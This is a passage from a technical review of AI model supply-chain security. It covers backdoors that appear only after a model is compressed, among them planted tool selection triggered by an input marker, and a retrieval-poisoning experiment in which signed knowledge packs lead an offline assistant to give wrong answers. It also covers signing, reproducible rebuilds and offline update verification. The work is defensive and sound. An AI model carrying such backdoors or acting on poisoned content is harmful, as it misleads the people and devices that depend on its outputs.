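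The simplest of the five methods hid the function adapter less well. The adapter chose the attacker's function on 14 percent of unrelated requests and scored 84.9 on ordinary tasks, compared with 98.8 for a clean adapter. A test of the compressed system would probably have caught these problems.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What can be genuine |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF | Full-precision model | Compression tool, person who converts the model |
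| QURA | Compression tool | Full-precision model |
| Translation | Full-precision model, ideally with knowledge of the user's format | Compression tool |
| AgentQ | Full-precision model, a trigger in the input, sometimes the name of a tool | Compression tool, installed tools |
| Adapter | Adapter | Base model, compression tool |

### Testing what the device will run

The most direct defence is to repeat the safety tests on the compressed model, using the device's settings and software. Dardini and colleagues say this would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments, but they knew what to look for. A tester who checks general translation quality could easily miss a swap that affects only two words.

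Comparing answers before and after compression makes the search easier. Li and colleagues propose giving both versions the same questions, sorting the questions into groups, and measuring for each group:

H = answers that were right before compression and wrong after it / all questions in the group

The company rejects the model if H exceeds a limit it has set. The safety adapter with NF4 wrongly passed 7 percent of targeted requests before compression and 71 percent after, so H for that group would be at least 63 percent. The grouping matters a lot because, if this were one of 20 equally large groups, the overall error rate would rise by only about 3 percentage points, which an engineer might blame on ordinary compression loss.

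Testers also need questions about the targeted topic, and for AgentQ they need the trigger as well. Liu and Yan found that the tool-selection backdoor never fired on inputs without the trigger, so comparing thousands of normal requests would reveal nothing. They recommend combining the comparison with a search for triggers, but they don't offer a finished defence.

Other checks did worse against AgentQ. The attacked models' weights looked statistically almost identical to those of clean models. Forcing the agent to produce only valid tool calls stopped the wrong-tool attack, but the marker still appeared in the calls every time, because a valid call can contain a harmful value.

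A compressed model has to be tested again whenever the format, the settings or the compression software changes. A publisher that offers nine GGUF types has nine models to test. Comparing a compressed model with the original also requires a computer that can run the original, which the device itself usually can't.

### Trusted originals and trusted tools

A company can avoid compressed copies from strangers by getting the full-precision model from its original developer and compressing it with software from a source it trusts. This takes computing time and enough memory for the full model. It keeps out models altered by strangers and, if the software is clean, backdoors like QURA's.

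To check the compression tool, the company can keep the original model and compare it with the compressed one. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for differences that are larger than normal rounding noise or that form suspicious patterns. This is difficult because some legitimate methods also round weights away from the nearest value to preserve accuracy. If the method involves no randomness, a second engineer could instead compress the same model with a separately obtained copy of the tool and see whether the weights match exactly. This check won't reveal tampering if both copies came from the same compromised source.

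A trusted compression tool doesn't stop the GGUF attack when the attacker is the original developer, because the tool correctly compresses a model that the attacker has already prepared. It also doesn't stop the adapter attack, in which the base model and the tool are both genuine. The company has to check every add-on just as carefully.

### Correcting the weights before compression

A third approach is to change the full-precision weights slightly so that they no longer round to the attacker's model. The simplest version adds random noise. Egashira and colleagues found that this works against the GGUF attack, but that the right amount of noise depends on the model. Too little leaves the backdoor in place, and the amount that restored secure code in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model damaged Llama.

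Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replace the random noise with a calculated correction, which they call QVec. It borrows from task arithmetic, a technique that adds or subtracts the difference between two models to add or remove a skill. They treat the shift caused by rounding as the unwanted skill and subtract some of it in advance:

corrected weight = w − α × (rounded weight − w)

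In the alarm example, each weight of 0.24 rounds to 0.2, a shift of −0.04. If α is 0.5, the corrected weight is 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26, which rounds to 0.3. The three weights then add up to 0.9 and the alarm works again. If α is 0.2, the corrected weight is 0.248, which still rounds to 0.2, and the alarm stays silent. A larger α moves more weights to the next step, including weights the attacker did not alter, and makes the model less accurate.

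The method needs no retraining. The defender compresses the model once to measure the shift, then tries several values of α and discards those that reduce accuracy too much. In one test with an 8-bit image model, the attack's success rate fell from 98.2 to 0.1 percent, while accuracy fell from 90.2 to 88.8 percent. In Gemma-2B, a small language model, the method reduced the share of answers with unwanted brand mentions from 80–93 percent to 0.07 percent, the normal rate.

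Other results were weaker. With NF4 compression, the correction lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 7 percentage points. On a 4-bit version of an image model designed for phones, one attack still succeeded 11 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent under an older defence that changes the compression process. For another image model, no value of α met the stricter accuracy limit against one attack, so the method left the model unprotected.

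The method's way of choosing α is also a problem, because the final step picks the value that best suppresses the attack. This requires examples of the attack, and Yang and colleagues assume elsewhere that the defender has none. A real defender would have to choose α by accuracy alone and might choose a value that leaves some of the backdoor in place.

QVec doesn't remove ordinary backdoors that already work in full precision, and its designers say it doesn't apply when the attacker supplies the compression tool, as in QURA. They tested it on language models with three formats simpler than GGUF, so its effect on GGUF models is unknown. The correction starts from the original weights, so someone who downloads only the compressed file can't use it.

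## Signing model files: the OpenSSF standard and NVIDIA's catalogue

Several of the attacks on compressed models depend on people running files without knowing who made them or who has changed them since. A digital signature can show both, but not whether the model is sound. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of shared software, published a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, presents the format.

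NVIDIA had already begun using the OpenSSF standard in its NGC catalogue, a site from which developers download models for data centres and edge devices. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025.

### From a folder to a signature

A model usually comes as a folder that contains the weights, some settings and, for a language model, a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, advises against signing each file separately. Users would have to fetch and check several signatures, and files from different versions could be mixed. For example, someone could combine the weights from one version with the settings from another, and every signature would still be valid.

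OMS therefore uses one signature for the whole folder. The signing program hashes every file and writes each file's path and hash into a manifest. It can hash several files at once and split very large files into pieces, which saves time when the weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged.

If an attacker changes one number in the settings file, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches the manifest. To pass both checks, the attacker would need the private key to sign the altered manifest.

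This manifest identifies the files but, unlike the one in Moran's update architecture, sets no conditions for installing them. An old model with a known fault therefore still passes verification. The Raspberry Pi experiment in the next section addresses this weakness.

### Whose key it is

The standard lets publishers choose how to manage their keys. The simplest option is a plain key pair, but users then need a safe way to get the public key. A company can also use a certificate, in which an authority that users already trust confirms that the public key belongs to that company. Either way, the publisher usually has to guard a private key for a long time.

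Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids the need for a long-lived key. The developer, or the automated job that trains the model, logs in with an identity provider such as the company's own login system. The signing program then creates a fresh key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, the public transparency log that also holds the approved programs for Google's Gboard training.

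The log lets someone who checks the model two years later confirm that it was signed while the certificate was valid, even though the certificate has since expired. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a company can also watch the log to spot a model that a rogue employee has released in its name. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can still sign a model, but the log will contain a trace of it.

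### Checking the file before opening it

The user gives the checking program the folder, the signature file and the expected identity or certificate. The program first checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the description of the free OMS tool. Other software should open the model only if both checks pass.

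The order matters because opening a file can be dangerous. Google (2025) warns that some formats for saving models let an attacker hide code that runs when the model loads. A file in a format without that feature can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. In August 2026, Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported that researchers had found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, the popular program for running GGUF models on ordinary computers, which exposed critical memory-safety flaws. Such flaws let a program read or overwrite memory that it shouldn't touch. If the code that parses model files has one, a malformed file can take control of the program during parsing, so a check that runs afterwards is too late.

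Hashing is much safer because the program reads the file's bytes without interpreting them. It still has to parse the signature file, but that is far smaller and simpler than a model.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signature immediately after the download and, ideally, again just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. The second check covers the time in between, when someone might have altered the file on the device. It also delays the model's start, because the device has to read and hash every byte, which may take a small camera a while. Organisations can add their own rules, such as refusing formats that can contain code, even when the signature is valid.

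### Who signs and who insists on it

NVIDIA's example is DashCamNet, a model for dashboard cameras. The user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the OMS tool, which reports whether verification succeeded. Because the certificate comes from the same catalogue as the model, an intruder who controlled the catalogue could presumably replace all three, much as an attacker can replace a hash printed beside a download. A company that had saved the certificate earlier, or got it from another source, would notice the switch.

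NVIDIA signs a model just before publication, after training, optimising and packaging it. An insider could change the weights between training and signing, and the company would then sign the altered version. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. A screenshot in NVIDIA's article shows a "Signed" badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature confirms that this is the copy NVIDIA published, but a user who wants Meta's assurance needs a signature from Meta.

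IBM uses the same tool and Sigstore to sign its Granite models. It tells users to accept only signatures from a particular IBM email address. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in incompatible ways.

The large hubs matter more because most people get their models there. Sigstore designed its tool so that sites like Hugging Face and Kaggle could check signatures at upload or sign unsigned models, but it presented this as a proposal. The Coalition for Secure AI says hubs should verify signatures and could reject models with invalid ones. Neither describes a large hub that requires signatures. A user who insisted on them would probably have to give up many popular models.

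Signing is also easier to set up than to use well. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examined about 3,900 discussions, from 2021 to 2025, of problems with Sigstore and four similar tools. People no longer had to look after long-lived keys, but many of the reported problems concerned command-line tools, verification and the rules for whom to trust. These complaints don't show how often people skip verification, but they suggest that failures are likely to be on the user's side.

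### When a model's name changes hands

Protection against model substitution through a hub depends on the rules for whom to trust. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Hugging Face identifies a model by the author's name and the model's name. Programs often download whatever model is currently under those names. In September 2025, Unit 42 described an attack it called Model Namespace Reuse, in which somebody registers an author name that its owner has abandoned and uploads a different model under the old model name.

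After an account is deleted, downloads of its models fail until a new owner registers the name and uploads a replacement, so a developer may notice. There is less warning when an author moves a model to a new account, because the hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one and downloads keep working. SC Media reports that if the old account is then deleted, and someone else registers its name and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect stops and programs fetch the replacement without interruption.

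Unit 42 registered some abandoned names and showed that a replacement model could give an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It also found orphaned models in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. According to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, the team got into the cloud systems behind both catalogues, and thousands of open-source projects referred to models in the same risky way.

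A signature stops this attack if the program requires one from the original author, because whoever takes over the hub name doesn't get the author's private key or login. A program that accepts any valid signature isn't protected, since the new owner can sign the replacement with their own identity. Requiring the author's signature might also fail if the author signed through Sigstore with an email address on a domain that has since expired. The domain's next owner could presumably receive the author's mail and sign as that author. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers can cheaply buy expired domains that image datasets rely on.

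Authors who abandoned their accounts years ago probably never signed their models, so an organisation often can't require a signature. For these models, it is better to request one exact version by its commit, an identifier the hub computes from the content, and to keep a copy in storage the organisation controls, as advice reported by OODA Loop recommends. A request for the old commit should then fail if someone has replaced the model. The drawback is that the program also misses legitimate updates until someone changes the commit it requests.

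### Files outside the signature

A valid signature is little use if the file that causes harm isn't in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested this with an attack that changes the wrapper code and metadata around a model. The wrapper is a small program that turns the user's question into a prompt and formats the answer. In the attack, it alters the answer only if it contains a hidden marker and the metadata file contains matching hashes. Someone who inspects either file alone sees little suspicious.

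The tests used only harmless changes, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. Across five main models, the change was visible in 91 to 100 percent of outputs without defences, and still in 75 to 82 percent when a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper and metadata. The reason for the drop is unclear, because the attack doesn't touch the weights and a signature on them shouldn't affect it. The attack is also less practical than these percentages might make it seem, because somebody has to supply a secret key when the program starts, so the attacker would need some influence over the victim's settings.

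The paper acknowledges that signing the complete bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack "by construction". OMS covers every file in the folder by default, so a publisher who follows it and keeps the wrapper in that folder has already closed this gap. The user must also verify the signature against the files actually in use and confirm that it comes from the expected signer, because an attacker who uploads an altered copy can sign all of it.

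Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option that makes the tool ignore files in the folder that are not listed in the manifest. This is convenient when a program stores temporary files there. But if an attacker adds a new template to the folder, the check will still pass, and the model may use the template. The option is safe only if the software that runs the model opens no files outside the manifest.

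### Compressed copies that don't match the original

The developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed copies that volunteers make and many people use. Volunteers can sign their own copies, but a dishonest volunteer can also sign a backdoored one.

One check is to compress the original again and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders can do this. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained a usable model file. For each, they checked whether an outsider could get the full-precision weights and the calibration data (statistics on which weights matter most, which guide the rounding), and whether the publisher had recorded the software's version and build settings.

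None of the 198 met all the conditions. GGUF has no field for the build settings, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone, and the researchers also searched the written descriptions. Nineteen gave the version of llama.cpp, but none fully described how the publisher had built it. For 148 collections, the weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, so the only thing missing was a record of the software.

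They then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four of the collections, all by the same publisher. "Match" in the table means that all the stored weights were bit-for-bit identical.

| What the researchers used | Files that matched, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Published information only | 1 |
| Plus the missing details, on an Intel-type processor | 7 |
| Plus the missing details, on an Arm processor | 5 |

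One of the two missing details was the recipe, which sets how precisely each part of the model is stored. The publisher had stored some parts of the newer models more precisely than the standard 4-bit method suggested by a label such as "Q4_K_M". The finished file shows the recipe, but the standard software setting doesn't reproduce it.

The other detail was how the software does arithmetic. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The single operation subtracts 5.60 from the exact product, 5.6088, and gets 0.0088. When llama.cpp searches for the best rounding step for a group of weights, such a small difference can change which step it chooses, and with it the stored values for the whole group. An Apple computer and a Linux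 machine with default settings produced different files for three of the four compression types tested.

Turning off the single operation made all four types identical on the two machines. It had almost no effect on quality, with a perplexity of 10.750 compared with 10.744. The idea came from an earlier proposal to the llama.cpp project, which had not adopted it by September 2026.

One file from an older version of llama.cpp never matched, whatever combination the researchers tried. When they recomputed one model's calibration data from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore have to share the original calibration file, not just the text used to compute it.

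### How much tampering the differences can hide

A verifier might accept small differences and look only for large ones. Without tampering, the two machines produced different values for about 0.2 percent of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and most of the differences were tiny. Random tampering changed each affected weight by about 20 times as much, so large amounts of it were fairly easy to detect. But a verifier who doesn't know which computer made the file has to allow for several kinds of legitimate difference, and Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million random changes could then go unnoticed.

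Carefully chosen changes were harder to detect. Slightly adjusting the stored values for one word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the three statistical tests detected the change. The same approach failed on "two plus two equals", but one success is enough to make the statistics a poor security check.

Checking a random sample of the weights has a similar weakness. If an attacker alters one of a million blocks, a verifier who rebuilds 100,000 of them has a 10 percent chance of including the altered one.

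Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding. The person who compresses the model would sign a manifest with hashes of the original weights and calibration file, the recipe, the software version and build settings, and the other components, such as the tokenizer. Independent volunteers would repeat the compression and post signed results to a transparency log. Ordinary users could then check the log to see whether others got the same file, without repeating the compression themselves.

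A similar check already works for ordinary software. In continuous rebuilding tests of Debian, a version of Linux, more than 96 percent of packages came out identical. Rebuilding seems realistic for popular GGUF models too, although the evidence comes mostly from one publisher's files, and someone would have to pay for the computing. Methods that compress models on graphics processors may not give repeatable results, so for those the researchers suggest attestation from a TEE instead.

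Rebuilding would catch a backdoor added during compression, as in QURA. But if the backdoor was prepared in the full-precision weights, as in the GGUF attack, the volunteers would all report a match and miss it.

An organisation that compresses its own models has a simpler option. Once the engineer at the cement plant has checked the original's signature and tested the compressed file, she can sign that file with the plant's own key. The camera then checks the file it will run.

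### Records of how a model was made

The Coalition for Secure AI wants publishers to sign both the model and statements about it, such as which process and inputs produced it or what it scored on a test. The coalition acknowledges that these statements are only claims. Users decide which publishers to believe, and can stop trusting one that turns out to have lied.

Two established formats cover much of this. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, includes a provenance record of how a file was built. CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials lists a model's components, which can include its datasets and starting models. In *OMS model signature and other attestations* (ralphbean), a developer on the OMS project explains that both can accompany an OMS signature in a common format.

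These records often appear after the model. A test result may arrive months later, and adding it to the folder would break the original signature. In December 2025, ralphbean (2025) proposed that the OMS tool leave such records out of the model's signature by default, so that new ones could be added without breaking it. Each record would then need its own signature, because otherwise anyone could replace it and the model's signature would still verify.

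SLSA and CycloneDX don't yet solve the problem with compressed copies. Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA has general fields that could hold the calibration file and build settings but doesn't require either. They want the bill of materials to include both as well.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a single chain of signed records, from the training data through the weights, the compressed copy and the running system to each answer. An auditor could start with one answer and work back, checking at each step that the record contains the correct hash of the one before. The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard. It was submitted to the IETF in March 2026 and expired on 2 October 2026.

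The chain would make it harder to swap a model secretly, but parts of it provide less assurance than they appear to. The training record includes the number of suspicious documents a filter found, which is zero in the draft's example. A developer could honestly sign that figure even if the filter had missed 250 poisoned documents in the dataset.

The record for compressed models lists how far compression moved the weights in each layer, so that users can reject models with unusually large errors. The draft includes backdoors that appear only after compression among the threats it addresses. But the sabotaged alarm in the earlier example would pass this check, because each weight moved by only 0.04, from 0.24 to 0.2, and ordinary rounding with the same step can move a weight by up to 0.05.

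The last link, signed answers, suits online services better than edge devices because users fetch the provider's current keys from its website. A factory controller without an internet connection can't do that.

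## Signed updates on an offline device: a Raspberry Pi experiment

An offline device must check a signed update using only the update itself and what the device has already stored, because it can't contact a server to find out which version is current or which keys the publisher has cancelled. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, preprint, October 2026) tested how well a Raspberry Pi 5, the type of computer that runs the belt camera at the cement plant, can do this. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area, but they used open-source tools and have released their code and data.

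### What the updates contain

The Pi ran an assistant that answers questions from a local collection of documents. Its updates, called knowledge packs, contain documents and a search index but no model weights, so a new pack doesn't change the language model.

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant passages before answering. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects, and the index stores these lists. When someone asks a question, the Pi converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages (usually three in these tests) and adds them to the language model's prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer only from those passages, or else to reply that the question is unanswerable.

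The test pack held 950 passages from SQuAD 2.0, a public set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In practice, a pack might hold maintenance manuals for a ship or a remote pumping station, and a technician might bring it on a USB stick.

Most of the checks on these packs would work just as well on a model file, because they depend only on the file's hash, version and signing key. The main difference is that a person can read a pack's documents before signing it, but nobody can read a model's weights to see what it has learned. Packs can't replace model updates, since they give the assistant new information but no new skills.

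### Two ways to check a pack

Each pack comes with a signed manifest that lists the hashes of the files, the pack's name, a sequence number that rises with every release, an expiry time, the embedding model the pack needs and the key that signed the manifest. The Pi stores the sequence number of the installed pack and two of the publisher's keys, the current one and an older one that the publisher has revoked.

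Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared two verifiers. The simple one accepts a pack if either stored key matches the signature and the files match their hashes. The layered one tries only the key named in the manifest and rejects the pack if that key is unknown or revoked. It also requires a sequence number higher than the installed pack's, an expiry time that hasn't passed, and the right embedding model.

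| Attack | Simple verifier | What stops it in the layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older pack | Accepts | Sequence number |
| Current pack issued again | Accepts | Sequence number |
| Expired pack | Accepts | Expiry time |
| Pack built for another embedding model | Accepts | Compatibility check |
| Pack signed with the revoked key | Accepts | Revocation check |
| Pack signed with the revoked key, but naming the current key | Accepts | Signature check with the named key |
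| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejects | List of trusted keys |
| Altered passage | Rejects | Hash of the documents |
| Index from a different build | Rejects | Hash of the index |

The layered verifier rejected all nine attacks and accepted a genuine new pack. The simple verifier accepted six of the nine. The researchers chose the attacks, and the simple verifier has no rules about versions, expiry or revoked keys, so this result doesn't mean that two thirds of real attacks would get past it. The six attacks are still a concern because several need little skill.

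The first is a rollback attack. For example, pack 7 might give a wrong pressure limit for a pump, and pack 8 might correct it. Anyone who kept the old USB stick can reinstall pack 7 without stealing a key or altering a file, because the pack's signature is still valid.

Someone could also mistakenly supply a pack built for another embedding model. Its documents would be intact, but the Pi would compare two incompatible sets of numbers, so the search would probably return irrelevant passages. For a model file, the equivalent check would cover things like the accelerator chip and the version of the software that runs the model.

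### A mistake in the revocation check

The layered verifier originally had a flaw that let one of the nine attacks through. It tried each stored key until one matched the signature, but then checked whether the key named in the manifest, which could be a different key, had been revoked.

A thief who had stolen the old key could sign a pack with it and name the current key in the manifest. The old key was still in the Pi's storage, so the signature matched. The verifier then checked the current key, which was valid, and accepted the pack. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during a review, fixed it, added this attack to the tests and reran them all. None of the other eight attacks would have exposed the flaw.

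More established software has had similar problems. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes a flaw in one version of The Update Framework, a widely known design for secure updates. That release checked for rollback incorrectly on most of the files involved, so a remote attacker could make a device install an older version. A team that builds its own verifier should therefore test it with many packs it ought to reject, including ones whose fields contradict each other.

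### What the checks cost

The extra checks only compare a few numbers, so they added almost no time. The layered verifier took 4.55 milliseconds to check a valid pack, and the simple one took 4.53. Loading the verified pack and the embedding model took another 2.7 seconds. Turning the 950 passages into embeddings on the Pi took 28.8 minutes, or about 1.8 seconds per passage, so it makes sense for the publisher to build the index on a faster machine and for the device only to verify it.

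A model file would take longer to verify than the pack did, because it is much larger and because the pack's files were already in the Pi's memory during the main timing test. Reading several gigabytes of weights from a storage card would probably take many seconds. Checking the version, expiry and keys would still take almost no time, so slow hardware doesn't justify leaving those checks out.

### What an offline device can't know

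A higher sequence number shows only that an update is newer than the installed one, not that it is the latest. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022), the IETF's description of what an update manifest should contain, explains how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a device has been offline for a year and runs version 3, while the newest version is 8. An attacker can give it version 5, which has a known security hole, and the device accepts it because 5 is higher than 3.

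An expiry time can stop this if version 5 has expired and the device's clock is right. But an offline device's clock may be wrong, or the attacker may be able to set it back. Moran and colleagues suggest showing the expiry date to the person who installs the update, since people usually know what day it is. They suggest asking an online time server instead if that person is the attacker, but a fully offline device can't reach one. So a dishonest device owner is very hard to stop with an expiry time.

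Expiry times that are too short can also cause problems for honest users, because a device may refuse a genuine update that reaches the technician late. RFC 9124 advises giving the last update for a discontinued product no expiry time, so expiry can't help if someone later finds a vulnerability in that version.

An attacker can also withhold updates. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this an indefinite freeze attack when the attacker keeps presenting files that the device has already seen. Sequence numbers don't reveal the attack, because the device never installs an older version. The only sign on an offline device is that its current version has expired without a replacement.

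The Pi tests also assumed that nobody can reset the stored sequence number. A device owner might be able to do so by copying the whole storage card while pack 7 is installed, then writing the copy back after the update to pack 8. This would restore both the old pack and the old number. To prevent this, the device would have to keep the number somewhere that restoring the card doesn't affect, such as a protected chip.

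Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list other things they didn't test, including a crash between activating a pack and saving its number, and a change to the files after the check but before use. They used software to isolate the Pi from the network and generated the signing key on the Pi, whereas a real publisher would keep the key elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that the checks can work and add little overhead, but it provides little evidence about attackers with physical access to the device.

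### One key or several

The layered verifier rejects a revoked key only after the publisher's revocation notice reaches the device. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis assume that this notice arrives safely. Until it arrives, a thief who has the current key can sign packs that pass every check.

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, found that update systems at the time had weak defences against stolen keys or none at all. The Update Framework, which grew out of the same work, divides the power to approve updates among several keys. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* page describes four roles, each of which signs its own file:

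- The root role lists the keys that devices should trust for all the roles.
- The targets role lists the approved files, such as models, with their hashes.
- The snapshot role lists the current versions of the targets lists, so that an attacker can't combine files from different releases.
- The timestamp role regularly confirms which snapshot is the latest.

A role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures. The publisher keeps the most powerful keys offline. The timestamp key has to stay online because an automated process uses it often, so the design gives it very little power.

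A company might update 200 offline controllers by USB stick and sign every update with one key stored on its build server. If an intruder copies the key, signs a poisoned model with the next sequence number and puts it where the technicians collect their updates, every controller that receives the model will accept it.

When the company discovers the theft, it needs the controllers to stop trusting the stolen key. But that is the only key they trust, so they would accept any instruction the intruder signs with it, including one to trust a new key that the intruder controls. The company would have to replace the key on all 200 controllers by a method that doesn't rely on a signature, such as a factory reset.

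Now suppose the company has three root keys in separate safes and needs any two of them to sign. It also has an offline snapshot key, a timestamp key on the server, and two offline targets keys, both of which are needed to sign.

| What the intruder steals | What the intruder can do | How the company recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The only key, in the single-key scheme | Approve any update | Replaces the key on every device by hand |
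| Timestamp key | Hide new updates until the snapshot file expires | Uses the root keys to name a new timestamp key |
| One of the two targets keys | Nothing with that key alone | Uses the root keys to name a new targets key |
| Both targets keys, the snapshot key and the timestamp key | Approve any update | Uses the root keys to name new keys, then repairs affected devices |
| Two root keys | Replace all the other keys | Replaces the root keys on every device by hand |

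The same break-in at the build server now gives the intruder only the timestamp key, so they can delay updates for a while but can't approve a model. The last row is as bad as the first, but it requires stealing two keys from two safes, which is much harder than copying one from a server. After such a theft, The Update Framework advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware.

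A thief can also use a stolen key to block later updates by signing one with a very high sequence number, such as four billion, which makes every genuine update afterwards look old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. Its devices delete their stored snapshot and timestamp files, including the inflated version numbers, when someone uses the root keys to replace a snapshot or timestamp key. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis don't describe a way to lower the number stored on the Pi, so revoking the stolen key wouldn't by itself make the Pi accept genuine updates again.

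Parts of The Update Framework suit offline devices well. A controller that has missed several changes of root keys can catch up by reading the missed root files in order, because enough of the previous keys must sign each new file. The technician can bring all these files on the same stick. The timestamp role is less useful because it depends on short expiry times, and a controller visited every three months needs a timestamp that lasts about as long. An attacker who intercepts the stick could therefore hide an update for months without raising an alarm.

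### Cars and very small devices

The Uptane standard uses the same roles for updates to cars. It covers threats ranging from reading or blocking updates to taking control of the vehicle. A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, so the snapshot role is particularly useful because it records which software images the manufacturer released together. A new model in the car's camera might work badly with old software in the braking system, even if both have valid signatures.

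The IETF's manifest is for devices that may be too small to handle several separate files, so it puts everything in one compact document. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), still a draft in June 2026, defines how to encode the manifest. It requires the device to check the signature before processing any other part of the manifest, for the same reason that a user should verify a model file before opening it.

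RFC 9124 describes a simpler way to limit the damage from a stolen key. The device permanently trusts one main key, which the publisher uses only to approve the keys for everyday signing. If someone steals an everyday key, the publisher can approve a new one without replacing the main key. The device still needs to learn that the old key is no longer valid, or the old key's approval has to expire, which again requires a reliable clock.

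An attacker can also misuse a signing key without copying it. Many companies keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never reveals the key. RFC 9124 warns that an intruder who controls a server connected to the module can use it to sign a bad update. It therefore recommends preparing manifests for large fleets and critical equipment in a protected environment, such as a computer with no network connection.

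### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

None of these designs helps if the publisher signs bad content. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this with 30 questions that their 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950. When they gave the pack a higher sequence number and signed it with the publisher's current key, both verifiers accepted it.

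After the update, the model answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. On average, poisoned passages took up 2.9 of the three available places, displacing nearly all the genuine ones. The model's settings ruled out random variation, so chance can't explain the drop.

The assistant's further checks on its answers stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. The first check makes the assistant decline to answer when even the best passage scores below 0.50 for relevance to the question. Poisoned passages averaged 0.80 because they repeated the question, while genuine passages averaged 0.60 for answerable questions.

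Another check, which looked for the answer's wording in the retrieved passages, caught the one failure. In the last check, a second model estimated the probability that the passages supported the answer. Its average for the planted answers was 0.92, which is reasonable because the passages did support them. All three checks depend on the documents being true.

The experiment was small, with one device, one family of language models, one dataset and 30 questions. The attack was also fairly conspicuous, since it increased the number of passages by about 16 percent, and an editor might well have noticed 150 passages that all followed the same pattern. But the model reads only three passages at a time, so the attack's success probably depends on the number of bad passages per question rather than their share of the pack. If so, an attacker targeting one pressure limit could succeed by adding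 about five passages to a much larger manual. The experiment didn't test how few would be enough.

A publisher is more likely to catch this in documents than in model weights, because someone can read the new passages before signing. The publisher can also test either kind of update before signing by asking the assistant a fixed set of questions with known answers, but the test helps only if the questions cover whatever the attacker changed.

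### Updating a few devices first

Since a bad update can pass every check, a staged rollout is sensible. The operator updates a few devices, watches them for a while and then continues with larger groups. RFC 9124 includes manifest features that help with this, such as limiting an update to devices that run certain versions, or having a device store an update now and install it later.

Suppose a factory has 40 inspection cameras, two of which have an older sensor that the new model can't handle. If an engineer tries the model on two cameras chosen at random, the chance of including an affected one is about 10 percent. With ten cameras, it is about 44 percent. She would do better to include at least one camera of every type in the first group.

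Checking whether an update worked is slow on offline devices, because the results may not come back until the next visit. The operator also needs to trust those results. RFC 9124 says devices should send status reports over a protected channel, since an attacker who can alter the reports could make a failing update look successful.

A staged rollout reveals faults that occur in normal use, but it is much less likely to reveal a backdoor. It also doesn't stop a thief who has the signing key from sending a bad model to every device at once. The operator can prevent that by making the devices require a second signature, which she gives to one group at a time.

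### Going back to the previous version

If an update fails, the device needs a working version to return to. Devices commonly keep two storage areas, running the old model from one and writing the new model to the other, so a power cut during the update leaves the old model intact. The 2026 draft allows a device to return to the next most recent valid version if the newest one crashes, stops responding or fails its hash check.

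A safe return looks much like a rollback attack, since in both cases an older signed version replaces a newer one. They differ in who chooses the old version and which old versions are allowed. In a safe return, the device follows a policy its operator has approved, usually by going back to the version it ran just before. In a rollback attack, someone without that authority chooses the old version, probably because it has a known fault.

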